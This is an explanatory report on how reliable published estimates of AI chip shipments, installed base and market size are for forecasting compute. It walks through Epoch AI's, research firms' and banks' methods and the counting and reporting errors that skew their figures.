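# How reliable are research-firm estimates of AI chip shipments and market size for forecasting compute?

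## What does a compute forecast need to know, and who supplies the numbers?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a data-centre processor built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Examples include Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. The combined computing power of these chips, called compute, limits how large a model developers can train and how many people can use it at once. Forecasts of AI progress and of AI's electricity demand therefore often start from the number of AI chips in the world and how fast that number grows. Chipmakers rarely publish either figure. Research firms, bank analysts and open databases offer estimates instead, and errors in those estimates pass into the forecasts.

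*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, estimates how much text the newest Nvidia chips could generate. It starts from Epoch AI's own estimate that 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million of the later GB300 had been sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 of these chips, so the researchers assumed about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks. They calculated that one GB200 rack, running a large open model on requests of moderate length, would produce about 400,000 tokens (word fragments) per second. Multiplying by the number of racks, and doing the same for the GB300, gave roughly 20 billion tokens per second. Most of the work went into the 400,000 figure, which the researchers checked against 111 measured test runs. But the total is just as sensitive to the number of racks, so if the true number of chips were a fifth lower,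 the total would be too.

### What companies report, and what is missing

A forecaster needs to know how many chips of each type reached buyers, who owns them and how fast sales are growing, but chipmakers mostly report revenue. Nvidia, the largest seller, publishes its data-centre revenue every quarter and separates computing products from networking equipment. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, computing products brought in $102.3 billion.

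To convert the year's revenue into a number of chips, an analyst needs an average selling price. At $25,000 per chip, the revenue would correspond to about 4.1 million chips, and at $30,000, to about 3.4 million. Nvidia does not regularly publish this average or consistently split its revenue by model.

Companies occasionally state a chip count directly. This report calls these statements disclosures and uses them to check estimates. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and the similar H200) outside China for $100 billion. Epoch AI points out in its sales database methodology that this works out to $25,000 a chip, though both figures look rounded. Amazon has disclosed a volume for its Trainium2, but Google gives no volumes for the TPU. Both Trainium and the TPU are own-design chips, which cloud or internet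 companies design for themselves, and for most of their history they have had no public sale price.

Shipments, the chips delivered to buyers during a period such as a quarter, are easy to confuse with the installed base, the chips in service on a given date. Shipped chips join the installed base after a delay, since the servers must first be assembled, installed and connected to power, and old chips eventually leave it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the token calculation, is meant to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, whether or not they have been switched on.

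### From chips to computing power

Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips alone is a poor measure of compute. The usual solution is to convert every chip to H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives as 1,979 trillion operations per second in an 8-bit number format. A chip's rating is its peak 8-bit speed divided by that figure. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

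Total computing power is then a sum over chip types:

C = Σ (Nᵢ × pᵢ)

where Nᵢ is the number of chips of type i and pᵢ is the performance of one such chip in H100e. The calculation works for a flow of shipments or for an installed base, so long as all the Nᵢ are of the same kind.

As an example, the rows below cover two of the product lines that Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2024. One row combines the H100 and H200, which have the same peak speed. The other is the H20, a version that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American limits on exports to China. The example leaves out the newer and faster B200, of which Nvidia sold about 200,000 that quarter. The unit counts in the rows are Epoch AI's central estimates.

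| Chip | Units | H100e per chip | Computing power (H100e) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H100 and H200 | 681,252 | 1.00 | 681,252 |
| H20 | 325,386 | 0.15 | 48,668 |
| Total | 1,006,638 | | 729,920 |

The H20 accounts for 32% of these chips and 7% of the computing power. It accounts for 19% of the spending at the approximate prices in the same data, $25,000 for an H100 and $12,000 for an H20. Treating all of these million chips as H100s would overstate their combined computing power by 38%, even if the count were exact. The figures in the table are also less precise than they look. Epoch's 90% interval for the H100 and H200 alone runs from about 580,000 to 797,000.

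Forecasters who extrapolate from unit shipments can also underestimate growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an index of its work on the subject, includes a November 2026 finding that Broadcom, which supplies Google with TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the second. Their total computing power doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, because the average chip was also about a fifth faster.

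H100e measures chips by their rated speed. It leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal when a model works through a long task. Epoch built an index that includes both and found that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit operations. Even a correct total in H100e could therefore give the wrong growth rate for a forecast of how many agents the world can run.

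### The world total, and who owns it

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of AI chips had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If each chip starts work one quarter after its sale, about 16 million H100e were operating at that date. The sales estimate replaced a figure of more than 15 million in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates to 8 January 2026.

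According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by the fourth quarter of 2025. This unit count happens to match the total in H100e because the average chip sold up to then was about as fast as an H100. The many slower TPUs, Trainiums and older Nvidia models offset the newest and fastest chips. Nvidia had about half of the units and over 66% of the computing power.

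Figures for the end of 2025 are already well out of date in this market. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, 2026) found that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The rise in the cumulative total from 16 million to 20 million H100e implies sales of around 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If sales kept growing at that pace, the cumulative total would have roughly doubled by the end of September 2026.

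Most of this compute belongs to the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, which here means Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle. (Some writers leave Oracle out.) Epoch AI estimates that the five held 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear as owners although they are among the heaviest users. Epoch's best guess is that those two and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025. For a forecast of the largest training runs, these three companies' total may matter more than the world total, but it requires a further layer of estimation.

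### Who makes the estimates

The longest-established suppliers are research firms that sell market data by subscription. Omdia and IDC cover most of the technology industry. Dell'Oro Group specialises in network and data-centre equipment, while Taiwan-based TrendForce specialises in memory and the Asian supply chain. TechInsights is best known for taking chips apart to analyse how they are made. The firms' customers are mainly investors and companies in the industry, such as memory makers planning their output or server makers tracking their market share. Subscribers get detailed tables and access to analysts, while the public sees only the figures that appear in press releases and newspapers. The firms tend to describe their methods in general terms and keep their models private, so outsiders cannot rerun the calculations.

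Research firms have some commercial incentive to keep these figures accurate. A memory maker can compare an estimate with its own order book, and a research firm that is badly wrong about its customers' own business will lose them. This check depends on what the customers know, so it should work better for Nvidia's chips, which pass through many suppliers and buyers, than for a chip that one cloud company orders, installs and uses itself.

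SemiAnalysis is a younger and more specialised firm. It publishes a partly free newsletter on chips and data centres, and sells detailed industry models to investors and companies. Its articles often explain the reasoning behind a price or cost component by component, but the full models are proprietary. It also makes some data public, including InferenceX, the collection that supplied the 111 test runs in Epoch's token calculation.

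Analysts at banks and brokerages such as Morgan Stanley, HSBC and Bernstein write for investors, who pay through trading commissions or research fees. These clients mainly want to know what a company will earn and what its shares are worth, so analysts often estimate chip numbers only as a step towards those figures. Analysts usually state their main assumptions in their notes, but the notes go to clients, and the public learns of them when a journalist quotes a line. Banks may also earn fees from the companies their analysts cover, which is a well-known reason to be cautious about the analysts' optimism.

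Specialists and banks can differ widely on basic inputs such as price. Epoch collected prices for a 72-chip GB200 rack that included $3.2 million to $3.5 million from SemiAnalysis and $2.6 million from HSBC. Some of the gap may come from timing or from what each price includes. Dividing the same revenue by HSBC's price instead of SemiAnalysis's would give 23% to 35% more racks.

Another group of publishers sells "market size" reports, which mainly estimate the dollar value of a market, such as AI chips, today and in some later year, with the annual growth rate between them. The publishers give away the headline figure as advertising and charge for the full report, which companies buy for business plans and investor presentations. Descriptions of method are often generic, and buyers may have no practical way to check later whether the total was right. Established research firms also publish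 dollar forecasts, which don't give the number of chips. IDC expects investment in AI infrastructure to pass $1 trillion in 2029, up from $318 billion in 2025, according to a New York Times article quoted in the newsletter Chip Briefing's *Weekly*.

Unlike all of these, Epoch's database is open. The data is free to use with credit, and Epoch publishes its method for each chip designer and the code for its models of Nvidia, AMD and Google. Anyone who doubts an assumption can change it and see how the count changes, which no subscription product lets non-subscribers do. Epoch writes mainly for researchers, policymakers and the general public, and also takes on commissioned research.

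Epoch's estimates are open, but they depend partly on other analysts' figures. Epoch estimates Nvidia's chip volumes by dividing revenue from the company's accounts by prices that come largely from SemiAnalysis, HSBC and press reports. For Huawei, it has no revenue model and combines outside analysts' volume estimates. If Epoch and a research firm agree on Huawei's output, the reason may only be that Epoch used the firm's estimate. A forecaster who averages the two as if they were independent measurements will be too confident in the result.

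Epoch says that it relies heavily on the publicly available part of analysts' research, and that nobody should treat its work as a substitute for proprietary research. Most forecasters and journalists are in the same position. The New York Times article attributed the difficulty of measuring global capacity to the industry's lack of transparency, and its reporters turned to Epoch and SemiAnalysis, among others. The public often sees only a single number, without its range, its date or a definition of what the analyst counted. Two such numbers can conflict because one analyst made a mistake, or because one included a product that the other left out.

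Epoch gives 90% intervals for its own figures where it can, and in most of them the upper bound is about twice the lower. It is most confident in its Nvidia estimates, which are based on reported revenue and broadly supported by Huang's disclosures. It is least confident in its estimates for Amazon's Trainium, where known data centres set a minimum and the central estimate depends on indirect evidence and limited analyst coverage.

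## What exactly is being counted?

Published counts of AI chips can differ severalfold for the same company and year. For 2023, TechInsights counted 3.76 million Nvidia data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, Nvidia's name for its AI chips), while Omdia put sales of Nvidia's two main AI chips at about half a million in a quarter. Both firms could be right, because they counted different products. Estimates also cover different periods and use different units, and journalists sometimes introduce errors when they report them.

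### Which chips and which buyers

Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA's GPU shipment volume last year was exposed* (2024) reports TechInsights' estimate that Nvidia's data-centre GPU shipments rose from 2.64 million in 2022 to 3.76 million in 2023, and its revenue from them rose from $10.9 billion to $36.2 billion. Dividing revenue by units gives an average selling price of about $4,100 in 2022 and $9,600 in 2023. Epoch AI puts the 2023 price of an H100 at $27,000 to $35,000 and of its predecessor, the A100, at $10,000 to $15,000. Both averages are below the lowest A100 price, so the count must include many less expensive chips.

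At least 1.55 million of the chips counted for 2022, or 59%, cost less than an A100, because $10.9 billion would buy at most 1.09 million A100s at $10,000 each. For 2023, the split between top chips and cheaper ones depends on the assumed prices. If the top chips averaged $25,000 and the others $2,500, the revenue would correspond to about 1.2 million top chips and 2.6 million others. The others probably include cards such as the L4 and T4, which Nvidia sold for video processing and for running small models. TechInsights doesn't list the products in its public summary, *Data-Center AI Chip Market 2023 Year-End and Q4 2023 Update*, so outsiders have to infer them from the price.

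As with the H20, treating every chip as an H100 would overstate total computing power, here perhaps several times over. Units grew by 42% in 2023 while the average price more than doubled, which suggests buyers were moving to much more powerful chips.

TechInsights also gave Nvidia 98% of the market, in both units and revenue. TrendForce's *Changes in the Landscape of the AI Chip Market* (2023) put Nvidia's share at 65.1%. TechInsights compared Nvidia with AMD and Intel, and left out chips that cloud companies design for themselves, such as Google's TPU. TrendForce included them and counted servers. An earlier TrendForce forecast, reported by Evertiq, gave the cloud companies' own chips over 20% of the AI server market. Scaling up from Nvidia's sales to the whole market gives a total about 50% larger with the 65.1% share than with the 98% share.

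Even two figures from the same firm may not be comparable. TechInsights' *Data-Center AI Chip Market* values the whole 2023 market at $17.7 billion and gives Nvidia 65% of it. That would be $11.5 billion, less than a third of the $36.2 billion in the GPU estimate. Nvidia's reported computing revenue for the year to January 2024, $38.9 billion, is much closer to the GPU estimate. Intel's 22% would be $3.9 billion, although Intel expected only a little over $500 million from its Gaudi AI chips in the second half of 2024. The total may include some of Intel's general-purpose processors, but that wouldn't explain why Nvidia's figure is so low.

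The definitions of buyer groups also change. Nvidia said that "large cloud service providers" accounted for about 50% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending July 2025, and that "hyperscalers" accounted for slightly over 50% in the quarter ending January 2026. Epoch AI takes the first group to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and the second to be those four plus Meta. On that reading, the combined share of all five fell from roughly 60% to about 53%, even though the two reported figures are nearly the same.

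### Which period

In late 2023 Omdia estimated that Microsoft and Meta were each buying 150,000 H100s, three times as many as Google, Amazon or Oracle. Reports from the time make clear that these figures were for the year. SiliconANGLE's *Demand for AI sparks increase in data center server spending* (2023) said Omdia expected the two companies to receive more than 150,000 each by the end of the year. Maruccia's *Server shipments for 2023 are down but revenue is growing* gave the same date, as did The Register, whose account was repeated in Thurrott's *Microsoft and Meta to Receive 3x as Many Nvidia GPUs as Google* (2023). PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion*, however, presented the figures as purchases in the most recent quarter.

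The mistake probably came from combining two separate Omdia estimates. The Omdia analysts Galabov, Sukumaran and Lewis wrote in *Server Market Will Be Worth Nearly $196bn in 2027* that Nvidia had shipped nearly half a million H100s and A100s in the third quarter. Tom's Hardware left the A100s out of its headline, *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*, and gave the buyer figures without a time period. PC Gamer, citing Tom's Hardware, then assigned those figures to the third quarter. Both outlets later described the 150,000 as Meta's purchases for 2023, in Tom's Hardware's *Meta will have 350,000 of Nvidia's fastest AI GPUs* and PC Gamer's *Meta's insatiable appetite for Nvidia AI chips* (2024).

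Adding up the buyers' chips would have revealed the problem, because the sum is well above Omdia's total for the quarter. Wallstreetcn's *Who grabbed the most NVIDIA GPUs this year?* (2023) lists nine buyers with 595,000 chips between them, and PC Gamer adds 15,000 for Tesla, which makes 610,000. Some of these chips were H800s, a version of the H100 for China, which Omdia may have left out of its total. But without the three Chinese buyers the sum is still 505,000, which leaves no room for any A100s or other customers.

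Treating 150,000 as a quarterly rate and multiplying by four would give 600,000 H100s a year each for Microsoft and Meta. The 150,000 figure was also partly a forecast, because Omdia published it before the year ended.

Differences between fiscal and calendar quarters can cause smaller errors. Omdia based its estimate for "3Q23" on the $14.5 billion of data-centre revenue that Nvidia earned in a fiscal quarter running from August to October. Epoch AI corrects for this by spreading Nvidia's sales across calendar quarters. If sales are growing 2.5-fold a year, a quarter that starts one month later will have about 8% more sales.

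### Dies, packages and superchips

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a package is the finished component that holds one or more dies and their memory. Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip, has one GPU die per package. The next generation, Blackwell, has two, so "GPU" can mean either the die or the package. Nvidia at first counted packages, so it called its standard rack of 72 packages the NVL72.

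In March 2025 Jensen Huang said that calling a Blackwell chip one GPU "was wrong" and that Nvidia would count every die starting with Rubin, the next generation (Rev, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*). Nvidia therefore named the Rubin rack the NVL144. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) pointed out in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, a SemiAnalysis article, that the rack would still hold 72 packages. SiliconANGLE (2025) nevertheless described Nvidia's plans as an increase from 72 GPUs to 144 and then to 576.

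In January 2026 Nvidia went back to counting packages and renamed the Rubin rack the NVL72, though the number of packages in it had not changed. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) quotes Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, as saying the company was "just being consistent" with how it had described Blackwell.

| Rack | Nvidia's name | Packages | GPU dies |
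|---|---|---:|---:|
| Blackwell | NVL72 | 72 | 144 |
| Rubin | NVL144 in 2025, NVL72 from January 2026 | 72 | 144 |
| Rubin Ultra | NVL576 in March 2025 | 144 | 576 |

The choice of unit also affects Nvidia's sales figures. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) reports Huang's comparison of purchases by the four largest cloud providers. They bought 1.3 million Hopper chips in 2024 and had bought 1.8 million Blackwell packages, or 3.6 million dies, by March 2025. The increase is 2.8-fold if Blackwell is counted in dies and 1.4-fold if it is counted in packages.

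In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwells. He explained that each Blackwell has two GPUs in one package (*NVIDIA at GTC October*, 2025), so the figure corresponds to 3 million packages. Huang also compared 4 million Hoppers over that generation's whole life with 20 million Blackwell and early Rubin GPUs through 2026. That is a fivefold increase in dies but only a 2.5-fold increase in packages. In the same speech, he described a rack of 72 packages as having 72 GPUs.

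The summary at the top of *Nvidia First Presents Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip* (Sun, 2025) gives "6 million Blackwell GPUs" without mentioning dies. That figure counts dies, and each Blackwell package contains two, but performance ratings normally apply to the whole package. Multiplying such a rating by 6 million would give twice the computing power that Nvidia had shipped.

Nvidia also has a larger unit, the superchip, which combines GPUs with a general-purpose processor. TrendForce (2025) reported that a Vera Rubin superchip has two Rubin packages with two dies each. NVIDIA (2026) said that new Microsoft data centres would grow to hundreds of thousands of these superchips. 100,000 superchips would contain 200,000 packages, or 400,000 dies.

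The price can sometimes show which unit a figure refers to. By August 2024 Google had ordered 400,000 GB200s for about $15 billion, according to a media report that Epoch AI cites. "GB200" can refer to a superchip with two Blackwell GPU packages or to just one of those packages. The order works out at $37,500 per unit, which is within Epoch's range of $33,000 to $42,000 for one package. HSBC estimated $60,000 to $70,000 for a superchip, so the 400,000 were probably single packages.

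According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Reportedly Shipping 900 Tons of H100 AI GPUs This Quarter*, Omdia even estimated shipments by weight, at 900 tons for the second quarter of 2023. That is 300,000 GPUs if each H100 weighs about 3 kilograms, presumably with its cooling hardware, but 450,000 if each weighs 2 kilograms.

### Servers and chips

TrendForce estimated that manufacturers shipped about 1.18 million AI servers in 2023, 34.5% more than in 2022. An AI server is a computer with one or more AI chips, and the number varies widely. Galabov and colleagues report eight chips in Nvidia's DGX server and 16 in an Amazon server that uses Inferentia 2 chips.

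If every AI server had eight chips, TrendForce's figure would imply 9.4 million chips. Nvidia's 65.1% share would be about 768,000 servers with 6.1 million GPUs, far more than TechInsights' 3.76 million. For both estimates to be right, Nvidia-based servers must have averaged no more than 4.9 GPUs each, which is plausible if many held only one, two or four of the cheaper cards. A forecaster who multiplied TrendForce's total by eight would count far too many chips and treat the cheaper ones as top models.

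Some analysts use a narrower definition. *Global high-end AI server shipments*, a DIGITIMES study by Hsiao, covers only servers whose accelerators have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that most of the powerful AI chips need. This should exclude most servers built around cheap cards, making the count more useful for estimating compute.

Server and chip counts can also grow at different rates. Evertiq reported a TrendForce forecast that AI chip shipments would grow by 46% in 2023, compared with 34.5% for AI servers. The forecasts date from different months, but both could be correct if the average number of chips per server was rising.

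The Vera Rubin rack holds its 72 packages in 18 removable trays of four, so an analyst could reasonably count it as one server or as 18.

Percentages of the server market are no easier to use, because converting them to numbers of servers requires a total, and firms disagree about that too. TrendForce expected AI servers to make up over 12% of all server shipments in 2024. For 2023, Omdia expected 11.4 million servers of all kinds, while TechInsights' *ODM Sales Soar as Hyperscalers and Cloud Providers Go Direct* gives over 13.5 million. Twelve per cent would be about 1.4 million servers on Omdia's total and 1.6 million on TechInsights'.

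### Errors in relaying the numbers

Some published figures are wrong. Wallstreetcn's account of the TechInsights estimate puts 2023 data-centre GPU shipments at about 500,000 for AMD and 400,000 for Intel. The same article gives a total of 3.85 million for all three companies, including 3.76 million for Nvidia, which leaves only 90,000 for AMD and Intel together. The most likely explanation is an extra zero in both the AMD and Intel figures, since 50,000 and 40,000 add up to 90,000. With the larger figures, Nvidia's share of units would be 81% instead of 98%.

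eTeknix's *Nvidia Ships Nearly 4 Million Data-Center GPUs in 2023* repeats the same two numbers beside the same total. TweakTown made a different mistake and gave AMD and Intel 710,000 between them. It also called the chips "AI accelerators", although TechInsights had counted data-centre GPUs in general. Several of the articles on this estimate credit HPCwire, a trade publication, so their agreement is no evidence that a number is right.

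Data Center Dynamics (2024) and Morales's *Nvidia shipped 3.76M data center GPUs in 2023* both report the 3.76 million data center GPUs alongside Nvidia revenue of $60.9 billion. That was the whole company's revenue for its fiscal year, including gaming and networking products. Dividing it by the number of GPUs gives an average price of $16,200, which would make the mix of chips look much more expensive than it was.

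A summary can even misstate the document it summarizes. The summary at the top of *NVIDIA at GTC October* says Nvidia expects to ship 6 million Blackwells in the first five quarters of production. In the transcript below, Huang says the company has already shipped them, in about three and a half quarters. The five quarters come from a later remark about revenue.

Before using a figure, a forecaster should establish:

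- which products it covers, and whether these include cheap cards and own-design chips;
- whether the unit is a die, a package, a superchip, a server or a rack;
- which dates it covers, and whether any of the period was still in the future when the analyst published;
- which companies belong to any group of buyers it mentions;
- whether it refers to chips shipped or chips in service;
- who published it first, and whether the units, revenue and price are consistent with one another.

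## How do firms turn revenue, server counts and factory capacity into chip counts?

Analysts mostly count AI chips indirectly. They start from figures that companies report or suppliers can observe, such as revenue, server counts or factory output, and convert them to a number of chips. Every conversion needs at least one unpublished input, and the error depends mainly on how well the analyst guesses it.

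### Dividing revenue by price

The simplest method divides a chipmaker's revenue by the price of its chips. If the company sells several types, the analyst first has to split the revenue between them:

Nᵢ = R × sᵢ / Pᵢ

where Nᵢ is the number of chips of type i, R is the revenue from AI chips, sᵢ is the share of it that came from type i, and Pᵢ is that type's average selling price.

In the quarter that Omdia called 3Q23, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $14.5 billion. Nvidia reported that $11.9 billion of this, or 82%, came from computing products and the rest from networking. Epoch AI's central estimate of the H100's price in 2023 is about $30,700. If all the computing revenue had come from H100s sold at that price, Nvidia would have sold about 388,000 of them.

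Nvidia was also still selling the cheaper A100. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2023) describes sales of the A100's generation as "significant" but declining, and gives no figure. If a fifth of the computing revenue came from A100s at $12,000 each, that would be $2.4 billion, or nearly 200,000 chips. The remaining $9.5 billion would correspond to 310,000 H100s, for a total of about 509,000 chips.

The table repeats the calculation for other revenue shares. The last column counts each A100 as 0.32 H100e, based on the ratio of the two chips' peak 8-bit speeds.

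| A100s' share of computing revenue | Chips | Computing power (H100e) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 388,000 | 388,000 |
| 10% | 448,000 | 381,000 |
| 20% | 509,000 | 374,000 |
| 30% | 569,000 | 367,000 |

Between the first row and the last, the number of chips rises by 47% but the computing power falls by only 5%. A100s and H100s cost roughly the same per unit of computing power, so a mistake about the mix of the two changes the total in H100e only slightly.

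Errors in the price level don't cancel out. If every chip sold were an H100, Epoch's 2023 price range of $27,000 to $35,000 would give between 340,000 and 441,000 chips. The price range is wide partly because buyers faced a shortage that year and may have paid more than later reports suggest. Price is therefore the weakest input for estimating computing power, though product mix is about as uncertain when estimating the number of chips.

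Omdia's figure for the quarter was "nearly half a million" H100s and A100s, which is close to the 20% row. Galabov and colleagues wrote that Nvidia's revenue had matched Omdia's expectations, and took this as a sign that Nvidia had also shipped the number of chips they expected. They did not present the figure as a separate count. The revenue match is weak confirmation because the same revenue is compatible with every total in the table. Dividing the whole $14.5 billion by $30,700, without removing networking, gives 473,000, which is also nearly half a million. Omdia did not publish the prices or product split behind its figure, so outsiders can't tell which calculation is closer to Omdia's.

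Omdia's total probably includes the A800 and H800, the versions of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia made for China. In its commentary, Nvidia attributes 20–25% of recent data-centre revenue to China and other destinations covered by new export rules. Removing the same share of chips would reduce Omdia's total from 509,000 to roughly 400,000.

Computing revenue also includes some things that aren't chips. Epoch assumes that 1–5% of it comes from software and cloud services. Complete servers are harder to adjust for. One cost breakdown put the price of an eight-chip H100 server 38% above the price of its chips, but most buyers got their servers from manufacturers other than Nvidia, such as Dell and Supermicro. Epoch therefore widens its price ranges instead of making a separate correction. It also treats sales of the L40, a lower-grade Nvidia chip, as zero, although one analyst forecast $2 billion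 to $3 billion in L40 sales for 2023. If those sales reached $2.5 billion, the model would wrongly add about 80,000 H100s to that year's total.

For own-design chips, analysts must estimate the spending as well as the price, because the companies that use them don't report either.

### Counting servers

Research firms that track the server market can multiply the number of AI servers by the average number of chips in each. To estimate what a single company bought, they can start from its spending:

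N = K × a / P

where K is the company's spending on servers, a is the share of it that goes to the chip supplier, and P is the supplier's revenue per chip.

According to a Financial Times article republished by the NZ Herald, Omdia uses disclosed capital spending, server shipments and "supply chain intelligence", which presumably means information from server makers and their suppliers. Omdia doesn't publish how it combines these inputs, but the article's figures allow a rough reconstruction. Omdia estimated that companies worldwide would spend $229 billion on servers in 2024, including $31 billion by Microsoft and $26 billion by Amazon, and that 43% of server spending went to Nvidia.

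If Microsoft spent 43% of its $31 billion on Nvidia chips at $28,200 each, Epoch's central H100 price for 2024, it would have bought about 473,000, close to Omdia's estimate of 485,000. The same calculation for Amazon gives 396,000, about twice Omdia's estimate of 196,000. If Omdia's estimate is right, only 21% of Amazon's server spending went to Nvidia at that price, which is plausible because Amazon installs many chips of its own design. The supplier's share of server spending is the weakest input when estimating a single buyer's purchases, because it can differ by a factor of two between companies and Omdia's evidence for it is private.

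The number of chips per server is the weakest input for world totals. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) gives IDC's estimates for the second quarter of 2026. Servers with GPUs brought in $87.4 billion at an average price of about $170,200, which works out to about 514,000 servers. Those servers would contain 2.1 million GPUs if each had four, or 4.1 million if each had eight.

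The right multiplier depends partly on whether IDC counts a 72-chip rack as one server or as 18. HSBC estimated that one such rack, the GB300, costs $3 million. That works out to about $167,000 per server if the rack counts as 18, which is close to the average price, whereas a single $3 million server would cost nearly 18 times the average. IDC doesn't state its counting rule in its public summary.

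Growth rates from the same tracker are also hard to convert into growth in chips. The number of GPU servers fell by 10.8% in a year, while revenue from them rose by 28.1%. The server count can miss growth in chips because newer servers can hold more of them. Revenue also reflects price increases, which server makers told IDC were mainly due to higher memory prices and component shortages. The tracker also misses chips that customers install themselves, because IDC classes a server as accelerated only if it was sold with an accelerator inside.

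Research firms publish more about what they count than about how they count it. IDC's *Worldwide Quarterly Enterprise Infrastructure Tracker* (2023), a brochure for a related product, lists the regions, types of buyer and units of measurement, but no data sources or margins of error. IDC also sells a guide to its server tracker's definitions, with chapters on when it counts units and revenue. Omdia has separate trackers for servers and the chips inside them.

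Dell'Oro Group's *US Hyperscalers Set to Deploy Over 5 Million AI Training-Capable Accelerators* (2024) is slightly more informative. It explains that the firm's component tracker covers revenue, units and prices by manufacturer, and that Dell'Oro forecasts component demand from shipments of servers and storage systems, so any error in its server forecast will carry over to its chip forecast.

### Working from factory capacity

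Almost all high-end AI chips go through a single manufacturing process at one company. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, uses an advanced packaging process called CoWoS to join a chip's logic to its HBM. The parts sit on a shared base called an interposer, and TSMC makes many of these packages together on a round wafer 300 mm across. An analyst who knows how many wafers TSMC processes can estimate the number of finished chips for each customer:

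N = W × c × k × y

where W is the number of CoWoS wafers in the period, c is the customer's share of them, k is the number of packages per wafer, and y is the yield, the fraction of packages that work.

TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* uses analysts' figures of 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later. If capacity grew steadily between the midpoints of those ranges, it averaged 53,750 wafers a month, or 645,000 for 2025. Nvidia's share was about 58.5%, or 377,000 wafers. At a yield of 97%, that would be 5.1 million chips with 14 packages per wafer, or 6.6 million with 18.

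The number of packages per wafer depends on their size. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for at most 28 interposers of 2,500 square millimetres or 14 of 5,000. The real number is lower because rectangles don't fit neatly into a circle. Blackwell's two-die packages need more space than an H100, so a wafer yields fewer of them. Manufacturers don't publish the number of packages per wafer, so Epoch estimates it from the dimensions of each chip's logic and memory.

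Yield matters much less. Epoch assumes a yield of 95–99% for the established version of the process, and *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reported a figure near the top of that range.

Capacity and customer share are the weakest inputs. In mid-2025, the Taiwanese technology publisher DIGITIMES projected that TSMC's capacity would reach 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Epoch uses a range of 90,000 to 110,000 for the same date. In June 2026, TrendForce relayed an estimate of between 120,000 and 140,000 for the year. About two weeks later, the brokerage Mizuho raised its 2026 estimate to 140,000 from 120,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026).

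The highest of these figures is 59% above the lowest. Much of the difference arises because the figures were published at different times, and analysts raised their forecasts as TSMC expanded. A forecaster who uses a year-old capacity estimate could therefore undercount chips by a third or more, even if every other input is correct.

Some capacity totals also include packaging firms other than TSMC. The estimate that TrendForce relayed adds 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month at these firms, for an industry total of nearly 200,000. Multiplying that total by a customer's share of TSMC's capacity could overstate the customer's chip count by about 40%.

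Banks also disagree about individual customers. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would need 595,000 wafers in 2026 and ship 5.4 million chips, or about nine per wafer. Zuhair's *NVIDIA's CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise* reports that UBS expected Nvidia to need 678,000 wafers, which would yield 6.2 million chips at Morgan Stanley's ratio. That ratio is lower than the one in the 2025 example, perhaps because newer packages are larger and some wafers are for other Nvidia products.

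Estimates for past years can differ just as widely. JP Morgan estimates that Broadcom, Google's TPU supplier, used 70,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024 and 96,000 in 2025, while Epoch AI attributes 51,000 and 81,000 to TPUs. JP Morgan's figures are 37% and 19% higher, possibly because they include chips that Broadcom makes for other customers, such as Meta.

Customers' shares of CoWoS capacity also change from year to year. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall because of demand for processors to run AI agents. Many of these processors are presumably general-purpose, so analysts may have to stop counting every CoWoS wafer as AI chips.

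Factory output also differs from shipments. Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters packaging about eight weeks before its sale, so to estimate the capacity behind 2025 sales, it moves the 12-month window back by eight weeks. This reduces the supply from 645,000 wafers to between 580,000 and 625,000. Some finished chips stay in storage for longer. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which a factory-based count would include even though they hadn't been sold.

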